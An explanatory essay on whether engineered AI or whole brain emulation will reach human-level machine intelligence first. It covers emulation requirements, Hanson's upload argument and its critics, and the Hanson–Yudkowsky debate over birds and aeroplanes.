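# Why engineered AI is expected to arrive before brain emulation

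## Two routes to machine intelligence and what it means for one to come first

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to build a thinking machine. Engineers would record the structure of a particular brain in fine detail and build a computer model that works the same way inside, so that the model behaves as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out what such a project would need. Outside technical writing, people often call it "uploading", and the economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about its consequences, calls an emulated person an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human or mouse brain.

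The other route is engineered AI. Here people design or train a program until it can do what a person can do, and they copy nobody's brain along the way. The large language models behind today's chatbots are of this kind. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, set the routes side by side and used the name "de novo" for AI that programmers build from the ground up. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI at least as smart as humans in most or all respects.)

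Brain-inspired AI, also known as neuromorphic AI, lies between the two. Researchers work out some of the principles the brain runs on and put them into a system of their own design. Such a system might learn the way a person learns, but it would have no particular person's memories or skills. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Eth mentions a model of a generic human brain, copied from no individual, which would fall between brain-inspired AI and emulation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly said, in an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that there is a continuum between looking at brains for useful principles and copying them in detail (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*).

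Which route comes first depends partly on how the two are defined. Brain-inspired AI copies no particular brain, so it counts as engineered AI. If it arrives before emulation, the engineered route has come first, even if neuroscientists did most of the work.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", two terms that many people use interchangeably. Given the same inputs and starting conditions as the original, a simulation produces the same outputs, but it may do so by a quite different process. An emulation produces the same outputs because it carries out the same internal chain of causes, at a chosen level of biological detail.

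The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who also put it in symbols. Take a system with an internal state x(t), which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which produces outputs O(t) by a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F also matches f when each state of one system is paired with exactly one state of the other. Without that condition, G could be chosen to give the right outputs even if F worked differently from f.

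An emulation of a real brain would probably fail the strict version of this test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the copy's starting state grows until the copy diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy then does something the original might well have done.

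Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it has no such memory. This is because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

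The same test helps with projects whose names overstate what they involve. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, which The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes as an AI model that the team will train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Part of the data will come from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and blood flow. Zanichelli and colleagues largely set that method aside because it cannot pick out single neurons. Such a model could be useful to medicine, but it would be a simulation rather than a copy of anyone.

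### What there is to copy

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when enough signals arrive close together. The pulse travels down a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next cell more likely or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Learning and memory depend on those changes, so a copy of a person has to reproduce a great many individual synapses accurately.

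A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) gives about 70 million for a mouse, 140,000 for a fruit fly and 300 for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Figures in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay on how to reach emulation at human scale, imply an average of 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per human neuron, or roughly 250 to 500 trillion in the whole brain.

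These numbers determine how much storage and computing power an emulation needs. Images of a whole human brain, fine enough to show its synapses, would fill between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), depending on the edition of the report. Running the model would take about 10 billion billion arithmetic operations per second (10^19 FLOP/s) and one to three million gigabytes of working memory.

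How much of this must a model include before it deserves the name? Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum. The model must:

- cover nearly all the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, which is the map of all the neurons and the synapses between them;
- distinguish different types of cell;
- represent each neuron at least as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires;
- run on the timescale of spikes, which means milliseconds.

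The report defines "nearly all" as 90% of neurons, while the web edition defines it as 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, so the threshold is a convention. A model that passes it is only a candidate and may not be accurate, so researchers must still measure how closely its behaviour matches that of the biological original.

The longer list in the Asimov Press essay also includes certain cells other than neurons, chemical systems such as hormones, and the changes in wiring that come with experience. Those changes are important to the comparison with engineered AI because an emulation that couldn't form new memories might be good enough for a neuroscientist studying vision, but would do a human worker's job poorly.

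### Scanning a brain, modelling it and running it

Sandberg and Bostrom divide an emulation project into three parts, and each part takes the output of the one before.

Brain emulation begins with scanning, which with present methods happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across, and the experts whom Sandberg and Bostrom gathered in 2007 judged that a scan would have to resolve details of about 5 nanometres within each slice. Shape alone is probably not enough, because a synapse's strength and effect depend on its chemistry, and an electron microscope shows where the synapse is but little of that chemistry. Newer methods, such as swelling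 the tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can image it, keep more of the chemical information.

The next step is to turn the scan into a model. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram. It can't run until someone adds cell models, the equations for how each kind of neuron or synapse responds to its inputs and changes over time. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while elaborate ones track the separate channels through which charged particles cross the cell's membrane. Both kinds need someone to supply numerical values for their equations.

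Finding the right numbers for the equations is hard. Researchers can record living neurons and adjust the equations until the model's behavior matches the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues consider such recording one of the core capabilities that emulation requires, but they expect it to reach only a small share of the cells in large brains for the foreseeable future. To emulate a human brain, modellers would therefore have to infer most of the numbers from the structure and chemistry in the scan, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

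Finally, engineers run the model on a computer. This takes fast processors, but for mammal-sized brains, memory and the speed at which chips can pass data to one another are currently tighter limits. The model also needs something to sense and something to move, because a brain without inputs would be in a very abnormal state, so Sandberg and Bostrom include a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

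Hanson gives much the same list in a talk on his book, *The Age of Em*: cheap parallel computers, detailed brain scans, and good models of every type of brain cell. Of these, engineered AI needs only the computers. In Eth's analysis, hardware and AI research are enough to build it. This shorter list doesn't show that engineered AI is easier, because the AI research might have turned out to be harder than all the neuroscience, and for many years some well-informed people thought it would.

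### What "first" can mean

In one sense, the route that comes first is the one that first demonstrates a machine with human-level abilities, at whatever cost. Sandberg and Bostrom used this sense when they tried to estimate when emulation would "first be achieved" and set aside what its mature form would look like. They count a model as an emulation of an individual if its activity is closer to that of the original brain than to that of any other brain, and if it keeps most of the original's memories and skills.

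Even a demonstration can be disputed, because lifelike movement on a screen is weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain. In 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. A reply, *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, pointed out that the brain model did little more than pick from a small set of behaviours, which ready-made controllers in the virtual body then carried out. The biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team made the same point by connecting a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and training the combination to walk, as The Transmitter reports in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

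Coming first can also mean producing the first machine that does a human job for less than a human's wage, or being the first to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Hanson cares mostly about these two milestones. In his account, ems displace people from most jobs once they become cheap to make, after which the world economy may double in size every few weeks. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that, as of 2024, he expected ems to arrive before other forms of *cheap* AGI, so a very expensive engineered AI that matched human abilities would not by itself prove him wrong.

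Under these readings, different routes can come first. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, it ran at 1/120 of the speed of a living brain and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, so the model was not an emulation. But suppose a faithful emulation of an accountant needed the same machine and ran at the same speed. Emulation would have been demonstrated first, but the accountant's eight-hour day would take the supercomputer forty days, and no firm would pay for that. If someone then trained an ordinary AI program to do the accounts cheaply before the emulation's builders brought their costs down, engineered AI would supply the first affordable worker and very likely be the first to change the economy.

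Eth observes that for Hanson's future to come about, emulations must become cheaper than human workers and the economy must more or less settle into its new shape before anyone builds another kind of AGI, even though the emulations themselves might be working on one. Emulation would therefore have to arrive well before other kinds of AGI.

Engineered AI also has a less definite endpoint. A program can be better than any human at one task and very bad at another, so people may disagree for years about whether it has reached human level. Hiring decisions and economic growth are easier to observe, which is a good reason to define "first" before arguing about which route is ahead.

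In every sense of "first", the question is about order, not absolute dates. Someone who thinks both routes will take a century can agree about the order with someone who expects both within twenty years. The gap between the dates matters, and it can change when only one date moves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that emulation has bottlenecks of its own, so progress or stagnation in machine learning need not shift both dates by the same amount. The dates are still partly linked, because AI software already does much of the work of tracing neurons.

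People have cared whether emulation or engineered AI comes first partly because of safety. Eth argues that an emulation would already have human values such as compassion, whereas the makers of an engineered AI would have to find a way to build them in. The order also matters to them because an economy that runs on copies of people would be very different, for the copies and for everyone else, from one that runs on machines that were never people.

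## 1994 to 2008: the case that a brain can be copied without being understood

Robin Hanson spent nine years in AI research before turning to economics, and left with the impression that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people would ever attempt. He granted that many AI researchers disagreed. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would follow if he was right.

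Hanson argued that computers get faster whether or not anybody understands intelligence, so at some point they would match the computing power of a human brain while programmers still didn't know how to make them think. He didn't find this odd, because software keeps improving long after the hardware is built. Programmers in 1994 could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. In the meantime, computers might beat people at many particular tasks, but human work would keep much of its value because even the best tools would accomplish far less without a brain in charge of them.

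During that wait, someone might find another way to use a brain-sized computer. Neuroscientists might learn to identify small units of the brain and find a "good enough" rule for how each unit's state changes when its neighbours act on it. Hanson left open whether the unit would be a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells. Engineers could then scan a real brain unit by unit and run the resulting model on a computer. He called the result an "upload" and thought it would act like the original person even if its makers knew nothing about how the brain works on any larger scale.

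Hanson argued that such a rule should exist because ordinary physics and chemistry are local and finite, so a unit responds only to what reaches it. He also argued that brain states are stable under small disturbances, so a slightly wrong rule need not ruin the result. He added that the rule might be hard to find.

Someone could be pessimistic about AI without expecting emulation to come first. A year earlier the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued in *The Age of Robots* that AI programs had dealt with about a millionth of the problem, but he thought that imitating nervous systems directly was also very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious. He expected the fastest progress to come from building robots. Hanson had a further reason to prefer emulation, which he drew from the way programmers move old software to new machines.

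### Porting a program and porting a brain

Hanson explained the options most clearly years later, to the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Suppose you want to move a program from an old computer to a new one. You can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing. Or you can write an emulator, which makes the new computer look like the old one to the old software, so you never have to find out how the program works. Engineering AI is like rewriting the program, and emulating a brain is like writing the emulator.

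An arcade game from the 1980s runs on a processor that can carry out a limited set of instructions, such as adding two numbers, or jumping to another line of the program if the result is zero. To write an emulator, a programmer looks up each instruction in the manual and writes a short routine that has the same effect. Then she copies the game's code from the old chip without reading it. When she runs it on the emulator, the monsters chase the player as they always did, even though she may not know what strategy they follow.

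For a brain, the steps correspond like this:

| | Old game on a new computer | Brain on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder must understand | What each of the processor's instructions does | How each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its own state |
| What the builder only has to copy | The game's code and stored data | The wiring, and the strength of each synapse |
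| What counts as success | The same moves by the player lead to the same game | The same inputs to the senses lead to the same sort of behaviour |

This scheme requires scientists to understand only the types of cell. There are far fewer types than synapses, and a good model of one type works for every cell of that type once someone fills in the values for the individual cell. Everything that makes one person different from another, including what she knows and how she thinks, is in the details that the builder copies without understanding.

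The comparison is inexact in one important way, because a games processor stays the same whatever it runs, whereas a brain's wiring is its program and changes as the brain learns. A model of a synapse therefore has to include its plasticity rules, which describe how the synapse changes with use, as well as how it currently passes on a signal.

Engineers do copy things they don't understand. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Hanson to name a living system that anyone had first duplicated without understanding it. In *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, Hanson (2007) could think of no important case, but he offered several from outside biology. People record music and films, port software, and reverse-engineer devices by copying designs they only partly understand. Organisations copy each other's procedures without knowing why they work. Hanson thought people copy without understanding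 when a system is complex and they care mainly about its input-output behaviour. Recorded music seems to me a poor precedent, since a recording plays the same notes whatever the listener does. Ported software is a much better one, because it has to respond correctly to inputs that nobody tried in advance.

### How much understanding the builders could do without

Fourteen years after Hanson's essay, Sandberg and Bostrom stated the claim more carefully. They distinguished knowing how a piece of brain is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Emulation needs the first kind of knowledge, which consists of a database of the brain's low-level parts, plus the local rules that determine how the brain changes from one moment to the next. In principle, someone could have all of that without understanding how the parts produce intelligence.

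One of their examples is the theory that the brain ties concepts together through neurons that fire in step. If the theory is right, and this shared rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model of those neurons and connections will produce it, even if the modellers don't know the theory.

How much the builders of a brain emulation must understand depends on the level of detail at which they model the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels. At the top, the modeller describes what each part of the mind computes, which takes relatively little computing power but requires something close to a full theory of how people think. At the bottom are individual molecules and then quantum physics. The basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, but modelling a brain this way would take enormous computing power, and at the quantum level there may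 never be enough. Faster computers can therefore make up for some gaps in understanding. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected to work at a level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell.

The argument is compatible with emulation requiring some understanding, and Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly said that it does. Researchers need theories to decide which data to collect, and they need some grasp of higher-level brain activity to check whether a model is behaving properly. "Engineering rather than insight" is a good slogan, but it would be more exact to say that emulation requires insight into cells rather than minds.

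### Why engineering looked easier to foresee

Emulation also appealed to forecasters. Sandberg and Bostrom described it as a formidable problem with a well-defined goal that people could apparently reach by extending existing technology. They contrasted it with AI, which had no clear measure of how far away success was.

They picked a level of detail and worked out the scanning resolution, number of parts, storage and computing power that an emulation would need at that level. They could then compare those requirements with trends in the technology and calculate the earliest date at which the resources would be available at a given price. If the result was wrong, later measurements could correct it. Nobody could do the same for a program that thinks, because nobody could list its parts. Hanson therefore used his rough estimate for emulation as an anchor, and asked whether there was good reason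 to expect engineered AI earlier or later.

I think this is a fair point about forecasting, but weak evidence about whether emulation or engineered AI will arrive first. A task of known size can still take longer than one of unknown size, and if nobody knows how hard it is to design a mind, it might turn out to be fairly easy. The method also works best for computers and microscopes, which improve along measurable trends. Good cell models depend on discoveries, which are much harder to predict. One of the assumptions Sandberg and Bostrom listed, but had not established, is that scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to simulate them.

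Hanson later argued in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that both routes require people to understand something well enough to build a working replacement for it. For engineered AI, that is the whole brain, or at least nearly everything useful it does, while for emulation it is only the brain cell. He thought scanning and computing don't change the comparison much, because simple cells would also need less detailed scans and smaller computers. He concluded that which route arrives first depends on whether brains or cells are simpler to model, and he expected it to be cells.

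Hanson saw that the bet could fail if the simplest program that does a brain's work is simpler than the simplest adequate model of a cell. A brain can't be simpler than the cells it consists of, but such a program could exist if intelligence is basically simple and evolution happened to build it out of very complicated parts. Hanson doubted this, because people do a wide range of tasks and each machine up to then had done only a few of them. His case depends on two separate claims, that minds are complicated and that the cell behavior that matters to how the brain works is fairly simple.

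### Whether a model can ignore most of the cell

Much of what a living cell does has nothing to do with thinking. It repairs itself, makes proteins, takes in food and fights infection. If a model had to include all of this, emulation would be hopeless for a very long time. In an exchange in January 2011, some years after the essay, Hanson gave his reason for thinking that a model can leave most of it out.

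The writer Timothy B. Lee had attacked the software comparison in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011). He argued that an emulator works only because somebody designed the original computer and its specification lists which details matter, so the emulator's author can ignore everything else about the chip. Brains come with no specification, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out. Lee expected some guesses to be slightly wrong and the errors to compound, as they do in long-range weather forecasts. He also objected to the word "porting", which to programmers means adapting a program they already understand, and said the word Hanson wanted was "emulation".

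The weather is a better example than he may have intended. One of his readers pointed out that forecasts fail after a few weeks because the atmosphere is chaotic, but the same models still simulate realistic weather. Likewise, an emulation only has to do something the original might well have done.

Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (a post originally titled "Signal Processors Decouple"), answered the deeper objection, about the missing specification. The argument goes roughly as follows:

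1. A signal processor is a device that has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and its outputs.
2. Any such device can vary physically in vastly more ways than the signal can. Its parts warm up, vibrate and age, for instance.
3. If those variations leaked into the signal, the outputs would depend on them, and the device would do its job badly.
4. Whatever shapes the device, whether an engineer or natural selection, must therefore insulate the signal from nearly everything else.
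5. Brains process signals, and natural selection has worked on them for millions of years. So a modeller need only find the variables that carry the signals, and how each part of the brain transforms them.

The weather has no such function, so nothing has insulated its large-scale behaviour from its small-scale detail. As an exception, Hanson allowed that a signal processor can sometimes use random noise and will then admit some.

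As evidence, he pointed out that people still function after a knock on the head and can do most jobs under moderate doses of drugs, including drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal to each other. He also cited the artificial ears that 200,000 people then had, which were built without simulating an ear's biology in detail. He wanted emulations that could replace human workers, and the equivalent of a person on mild drugs would be enough for that.

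I find the evidence from drugs and knocks suggestive but limited. It shows that the brain tolerates disturbances to its chemistry, but not that a model can leave the chemistry out. Someone may cope with a little more or less of a neurotransmitter and still be helpless with none. Hanson himself said that nobody knew how many signal variables there are, only that they must be a tiny fraction of everything that varies in a brain.

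The artificial ear is a worse example because, as Lee pointed out at the time in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, engineers built it from an understanding of what ears are for, which emulation is supposed to make unnecessary. They had known for over a century how to turn sound into electrical signals. Lee also thought that Hanson had changed his position, since finding the brain's "key" signals sounds a lot like understanding the brain. Hanson replied that he meant only decent models of each type of cell as a signal processor. He wrote that researchers already had fairly good models of some types and needed them for the rest.

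Lee also argued that knowing a system's parts and the rules they follow doesn't guarantee that a computer can work out what the whole system will do. His example was protein folding. He doubted that even the most powerful computers would predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins, but it learned to do so from known structures and doesn't simulate the folding step by step. Its success therefore does little to show that a computer can work out the behavior of a whole system from its parts.

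### Cells that nobody designed

The physicist Richard Jones made the most detailed objection in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines. He began with the processor in a mobile phone. No two processors are identical atom by atom, yet engineers can predict exactly what each will compute, because its circuits were designed with sharp thresholds that stop small physical differences from affecting the logic. Jones called this a "digital abstraction layer" and saw no reason to expect one in a brain, which nobody designed.

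Jones thought that a neuron's information processing could not be separated from the chemistry that keeps it alive. All living cells process information using protein molecules that change shape when their surroundings change. An amoeba uses such molecules to find food. Neurons inherited this machinery and added new abilities, above all sending electrical pulses over long distances. The same kind of molecule opens the channels that carry the pulse, releases the chemical signal at the synapse and strengthens the synapse when a memory forms. Jones concluded that a true simulation would have to track molecules, which would need more computing power than any foreseeable machine could supply.

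In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson answered that evolution does design things, and that its designs follow familiar principles. Bodies have separate organs, use one main type of muscle for many purposes, and carry almost everything through one blood system. He argued that since every organ consists of molecules, Jones's argument would equally show that nobody could replace part of an eye or an ear without modelling it molecule by molecule, and people had already done that. He added that engineers, too, have chips that can rewire themselves, as the brain does while it works, and that randomness is easy to imitate. Most people who take emulation seriously, he said, already expect the scan to record a good deal of chemistry.

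I think the best evidence against Hanson came up in a comment on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Adrian Thompson had used a process that imitated natural selection to evolve circuits on a reprogrammable chip. The resulting circuit worked, but it relied on stray electrical effects that a human engineer would have tried to suppress, and it was very sensitive to the physical details of the chip. So selection can produce a working signal processor without the kind of insulation Hanson described.

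Brains need not be as delicate as Thompson's circuit. One that was would fail with every fever, and genes have to build working brains out of slightly different materials each time, which should favour designs that tolerate variation. But the example does weaken step 4 of Hanson's argument from something that "must" be true to something that is probably true to some degree. Another reader made a related point after Hanson insisted, against the economist Bryan Caplan, that the mind is literally a signal processor. The reader replied that evolution has to work with what it already has, so the brain may be an impure signal processor, and some of the impurities may be essential to how it works.

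Sandberg and Bostrom had already treated the matter as an open question. Emulation needs what they call "scale separation", which means that at some level of detail, what happens on the larger scale no longer depends on the particulars of the smaller one. Lasers and computers have this property, but turbulent fluids don't. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small causes in the brain can sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain lacked scale separation.

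### What the claim commits its holders to

Emulation can arrive first without a theory of the mind only if neuroscientists produce good models of every type of brain cell that matters. A model that is nearly right may be much less useful. Hanson expected early emulations to go mad if they got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong. The models also have to arrive before people learn from the same research how the brain's larger circuits work, since people could then write their own version. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has since doubted that anyone could get that far in copying a brain without understanding it.

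In return, they get a test of success that doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, treated an early emulation as an opaque box that talks back when you talk to it and might do a job if you give it enough reason. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a series of easier intermediate tests. A model should first produce activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. Later it should show the full range of the species' behaviour and ability to learn, and an emulated pet should be recognisable as that particular animal.

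These tests can show the builders that they have failed without showing why. If the monsters in the arcade game walk through walls, the programmer can check the manual. But builders whose emulated brain produces only noise would have to compare the model with living tissue, one cell type at a time, until they found the one they had modeled incorrectly.

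## 2007: the argument from birds and aeroplanes

In November 2007 Hanson was preparing an article for an issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on the "singularity", meaning the rapid social change that human-level AI might bring. He guessed that emulation would arrive first if it proved feasible within the next century, but he wanted to hear the other side. So he asked the members of a mailing list on artificial general intelligence for their strongest arguments that engineered AI would advance quickly.

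Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued only about whether engineered AI or brain emulation would come first, not about when either would arrive. He asked whether the first reproduction of a useful natural effect had ever come from copying biology at a lower level of organisation, without understanding how that level produced the effect. He wrote that one example would not surprise him, but that three examples, or a single major one, would.

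Yudkowsky also listed technologies that don't copy their biological counterparts, and Hanson quoted the list in his reply. Cars don't reproduce the biochemistry of horses. The same is true of sonar and bats, compasses and pigeons, and suspension bridges and spiders, and nobody builds a dam the way a beaver does. Yudkowsky concluded that people eventually understand natural phenomena that once seemed deeply mysterious, and then reproduce them by engineering. Because they understand the phenomena by then, they work backwards from the result they want and don't need to copy a black box part by part.

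Yudkowsky thought emulation seemed so plausible because people found it easy to picture. He compared its supporters to someone who argues that the first flying machine will reproduce a bird's biochemistry, because nobody knows why birds fly or can even define flight except as the thing birds do. He wrote that in 1890 anyone could imagine a machine that looked and flew like a bird, but a machine that flew in some other way was hard to imagine. How easily people can imagine an invention is a poor guide to whether it will come first, because it depends on what they already know rather than on what they will discover.

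He said that none of this meant AI would come soon. Someone in 1880 had no good way to tell whether powered flight would arrive before 1900. But they might still have guessed that the first flying machines would not have a bird's tendons, muscles and wingbeat, since ships were not like fish and trains were not like horses.

Hanson conceded that the lack of biological examples "should give us pause", but he asked whether anyone had ever really wanted to reproduce the input-output behaviour of complex biological software. His best example of copying without understanding was ported software, which produces a complicated computation, unlike a horse pulling a cart or a dam holding back water.

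### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have often wanted to reproduce a useful effect that also occurs in nature.
2. In the known cases they first succeeded with a design of their own, after they had understood how to produce the effect.
3. In no important case did they first succeed by copying the low-level parts of a living thing that they did not understand.
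4. Nothing that a forecaster can see in advance marks out intelligence as an exception.
5. So the first human-level machine will probably come from engineering and not from emulation.

Hanson accepted step 3 and disputed step 4. He could have challenged step 2 more strongly, because several of the cases are weaker than they look.

Engineers built sonar during the First World War, about twenty years before zoologists showed that bats find their way by echoes. Sailors steered by magnetic compasses for centuries before anyone knew that pigeons can sense the Earth's magnetic field. The inventors therefore could not have chosen to copy either animal. These devices show that people can produce an effect without copying nature, but not which approach is quicker, since nobody tried copying the animals.

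Cars are a fairer case. In 1813 the engineer William Brunton built a steam locomotive pushed by a pair of mechanical legs. Locomotives with driven wheels had already run by then, and that design lasted. Flight is the best case, because many inventors built flapping machines and none of these carried a person before the balloon did in 1783 or the aeroplane did in 1903. The balloon conflicts with one detail of Yudkowsky's story, though, because by 1890 people had been flying for over a century in something that looked nothing like a bird. George Cayley had also sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799. Both gave a forecaster in 1890 better grounds for expecting an unbirdlike machine than the history of ships and trains did.

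The strength of the conclusion depends a good deal on which cases are counted. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating such chances, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next case will be an exception after n cases without one. Yudkowsky's five devices and the aeroplane make six cases, so the chance that intelligence breaks the pattern is one in eight. If only the car and the aeroplane count, it is one in four. The rule assumes that nobody picked the cases to make a point, so neither figure is a serious forecast, but the pattern may rest on only two examples.

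The compass also counts against the claim that understanding comes first. Sailors were using it long before William Gilbert argued in 1600 that the Earth is itself a magnet. People likewise built dams and rope bridges by trial and error, with no theory of structures. History therefore supports "engineers use their own designs" better than it supports "engineers understand the thing before they build it". This helps the case for engineered AI. Hanson expected a long wait because nobody knew how intelligence works, and if inventors can often do without a theory, the wait might be shorter than he thought. (Trained neural networks, which their makers understand only in part, may be another instance.)

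### Cases that might break the pattern

Yudkowsky said he could think of no exception himself but allowed that some might exist. Biology offers several candidates.

Farmers bred better wheat and faster horses for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. Brewers saved yeast from one batch to start the next long before Louis Pasteur showed in the nineteenth century that living yeast causes fermentation. In 1885 Pasteur dried material from infected rabbits to weaken it and used it to treat a boy for rabies, before anyone had seen the rabies virus or knew what a virus was. In each case people got a useful biological effect without understanding its mechanism.

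But none of them had to build a copy. Wheat, yeast and viruses reproduce on their own, and the breeder or brewer only chooses which ones do. Emulation involves moving a working system from living tissue into a computer, where no natural process will do the copying. These cases show that people can exploit what they don't understand, but they aren't examples of what Yudkowsky asked for, a copy that someone had built from the lower level up.

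A closer case came in 2010, three years after the exchange, when scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute took a bacterium's genome, stored on a computer as about a million letters, and made the DNA from chemicals. They put it into a cell of a related species, which then lived and divided under the control of the new genome. In 2016 the institute produced a cut-down version with 473 genes, and its scientists did not know what 149 of them did. They had copied, letter by letter, instructions they could not fully explain. Nobody had by then designed a bacterium from first principles, so in this case copying came first.

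This example supports emulation less than it might seem, because the scientists built the DNA but relied on an existing living cell to read it and carry out its instructions. In terms of the arcade game, they copied the code and ran it on a processor from the original maker. The builders of a brain emulation would also have to supply the processor, in the form of cell models, and Hanson agreed that they would have to understand that part.

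Speech fits Yudkowsky's argument less well, because it is closer to behaviour than to chemistry. In 1791 Wolfgang von Kempelen described a speaking machine with bellows for lungs, a reed for vocal cords and a flexible mouth that the operator shaped by hand. It could say words and short sentences. One of the earliest talking machines was therefore a crude copy of human anatomy, though not a blind one, since Kempelen knew roughly what each organ was for. Electronic synthesisers that work on other principles came much later.

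### Whether thinking is like flying

Yudkowsky expected people to object that intelligence is different because "this time" the mystery is real. He had a good answer, since flight and the chemistry of life once looked just as mysterious. Hanson instead objected that intelligence is a different kind of target, because what people want from a brain is a complicated relation between its inputs and outputs.

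The difference matters because an engineer can state the requirements for flight briefly. The machine needs enough lift to support its weight and enough thrust to overcome drag, and the pilot must be able to keep it balanced. An inventor can measure each of these separately, and can use a wind tunnel to compare two small model wings in an afternoon, before anyone flies. In 2007 there was no such list for intelligence. When Yudkowsky returned to the subject on his blog the next year, one reader wanted to ban the comparison because everybody can see when something is flying, but nobody had clearly said what the "I" in "AI" is.

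A critic in a later online discussion took this further. He argued that birds have a solution to the problem of flight but don't define the problem, and that flight is the only thing birds do that people want from an aeroplane. But a robot butler, to be as useful as a human one, must know what words mean in a particular social setting and much else about people. If much of what we call intelligence consists of such detailed knowledge, then the human brain contains the knowledge an AI would need as well as one way of acquiring it, so there is more reason to copy the brain.

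The other side replied that a general learner could pick up such knowledge quickly. If a fairly simple program can learn what people know from what they say, write and do, then engineers have to find the learning method, which might be a compact principle like lift. But if evolution built most of the knowledge into the brain, or if the knowledge is too tacit for a machine to learn by observing people, then intelligence belongs in a different class from flight.

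Hanson's own class has problems too. His question about complex biological software assumed that the answer was no, but people had long wanted machines to do some of the brain's computing. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic, and the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. The engineers did not scan or copy a mathematician or a chess player in either case, so the precedents for reproducing what brains compute also favour engineering. Hanson could reasonably reply that these were narrow tasks and that the comparison that matters is with everything a worker does, but that leaves him with no biological precedent. The examples on his side, such as ported software, are systems that people designed.

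### Unnecessary, harder or later

People use the slogan "Planes don't flap their wings" to support three different claims: that copying nature is unnecessary, that it is harder than designing something new, and that it comes later.

The aeroplane shows that flight did not require copying birds. Hanson and Yudkowsky were never mainly arguing about whether this holds for thought, since Hanson did not say that engineered AI was impossible. An approach can also be unnecessary and still come first. Pasteur and his successors made vaccines from whole microbes, weakened or killed. Doctors had been using whole microbes for about a century when American regulators licensed a hepatitis B vaccine in 1986 that showed the rest of the microbe wasn't needed, since it contains just one of the virus's proteins, which yeast cells make from a copied gene.

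There is better evidence that copying is harder, at least for wings. In 2010, more than a hundred years after the Wright brothers flew, a University of Toronto team kept a human-powered aircraft with flapping wings in the air for about twenty seconds. Even that machine copied only the motion of a bird and none of its tissue. In an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2022), the physicist Max Tegmark said he expected that building human-level intelligence from scratch would be easier than working out exactly how our brain works, just as building an aeroplane was easier than building a mechanical bird. Even if he is right, supporters of emulation can reply that this is the wrong comparison, because they hope good models of the brain's cells will be enough, without a full understanding of how the brain works.

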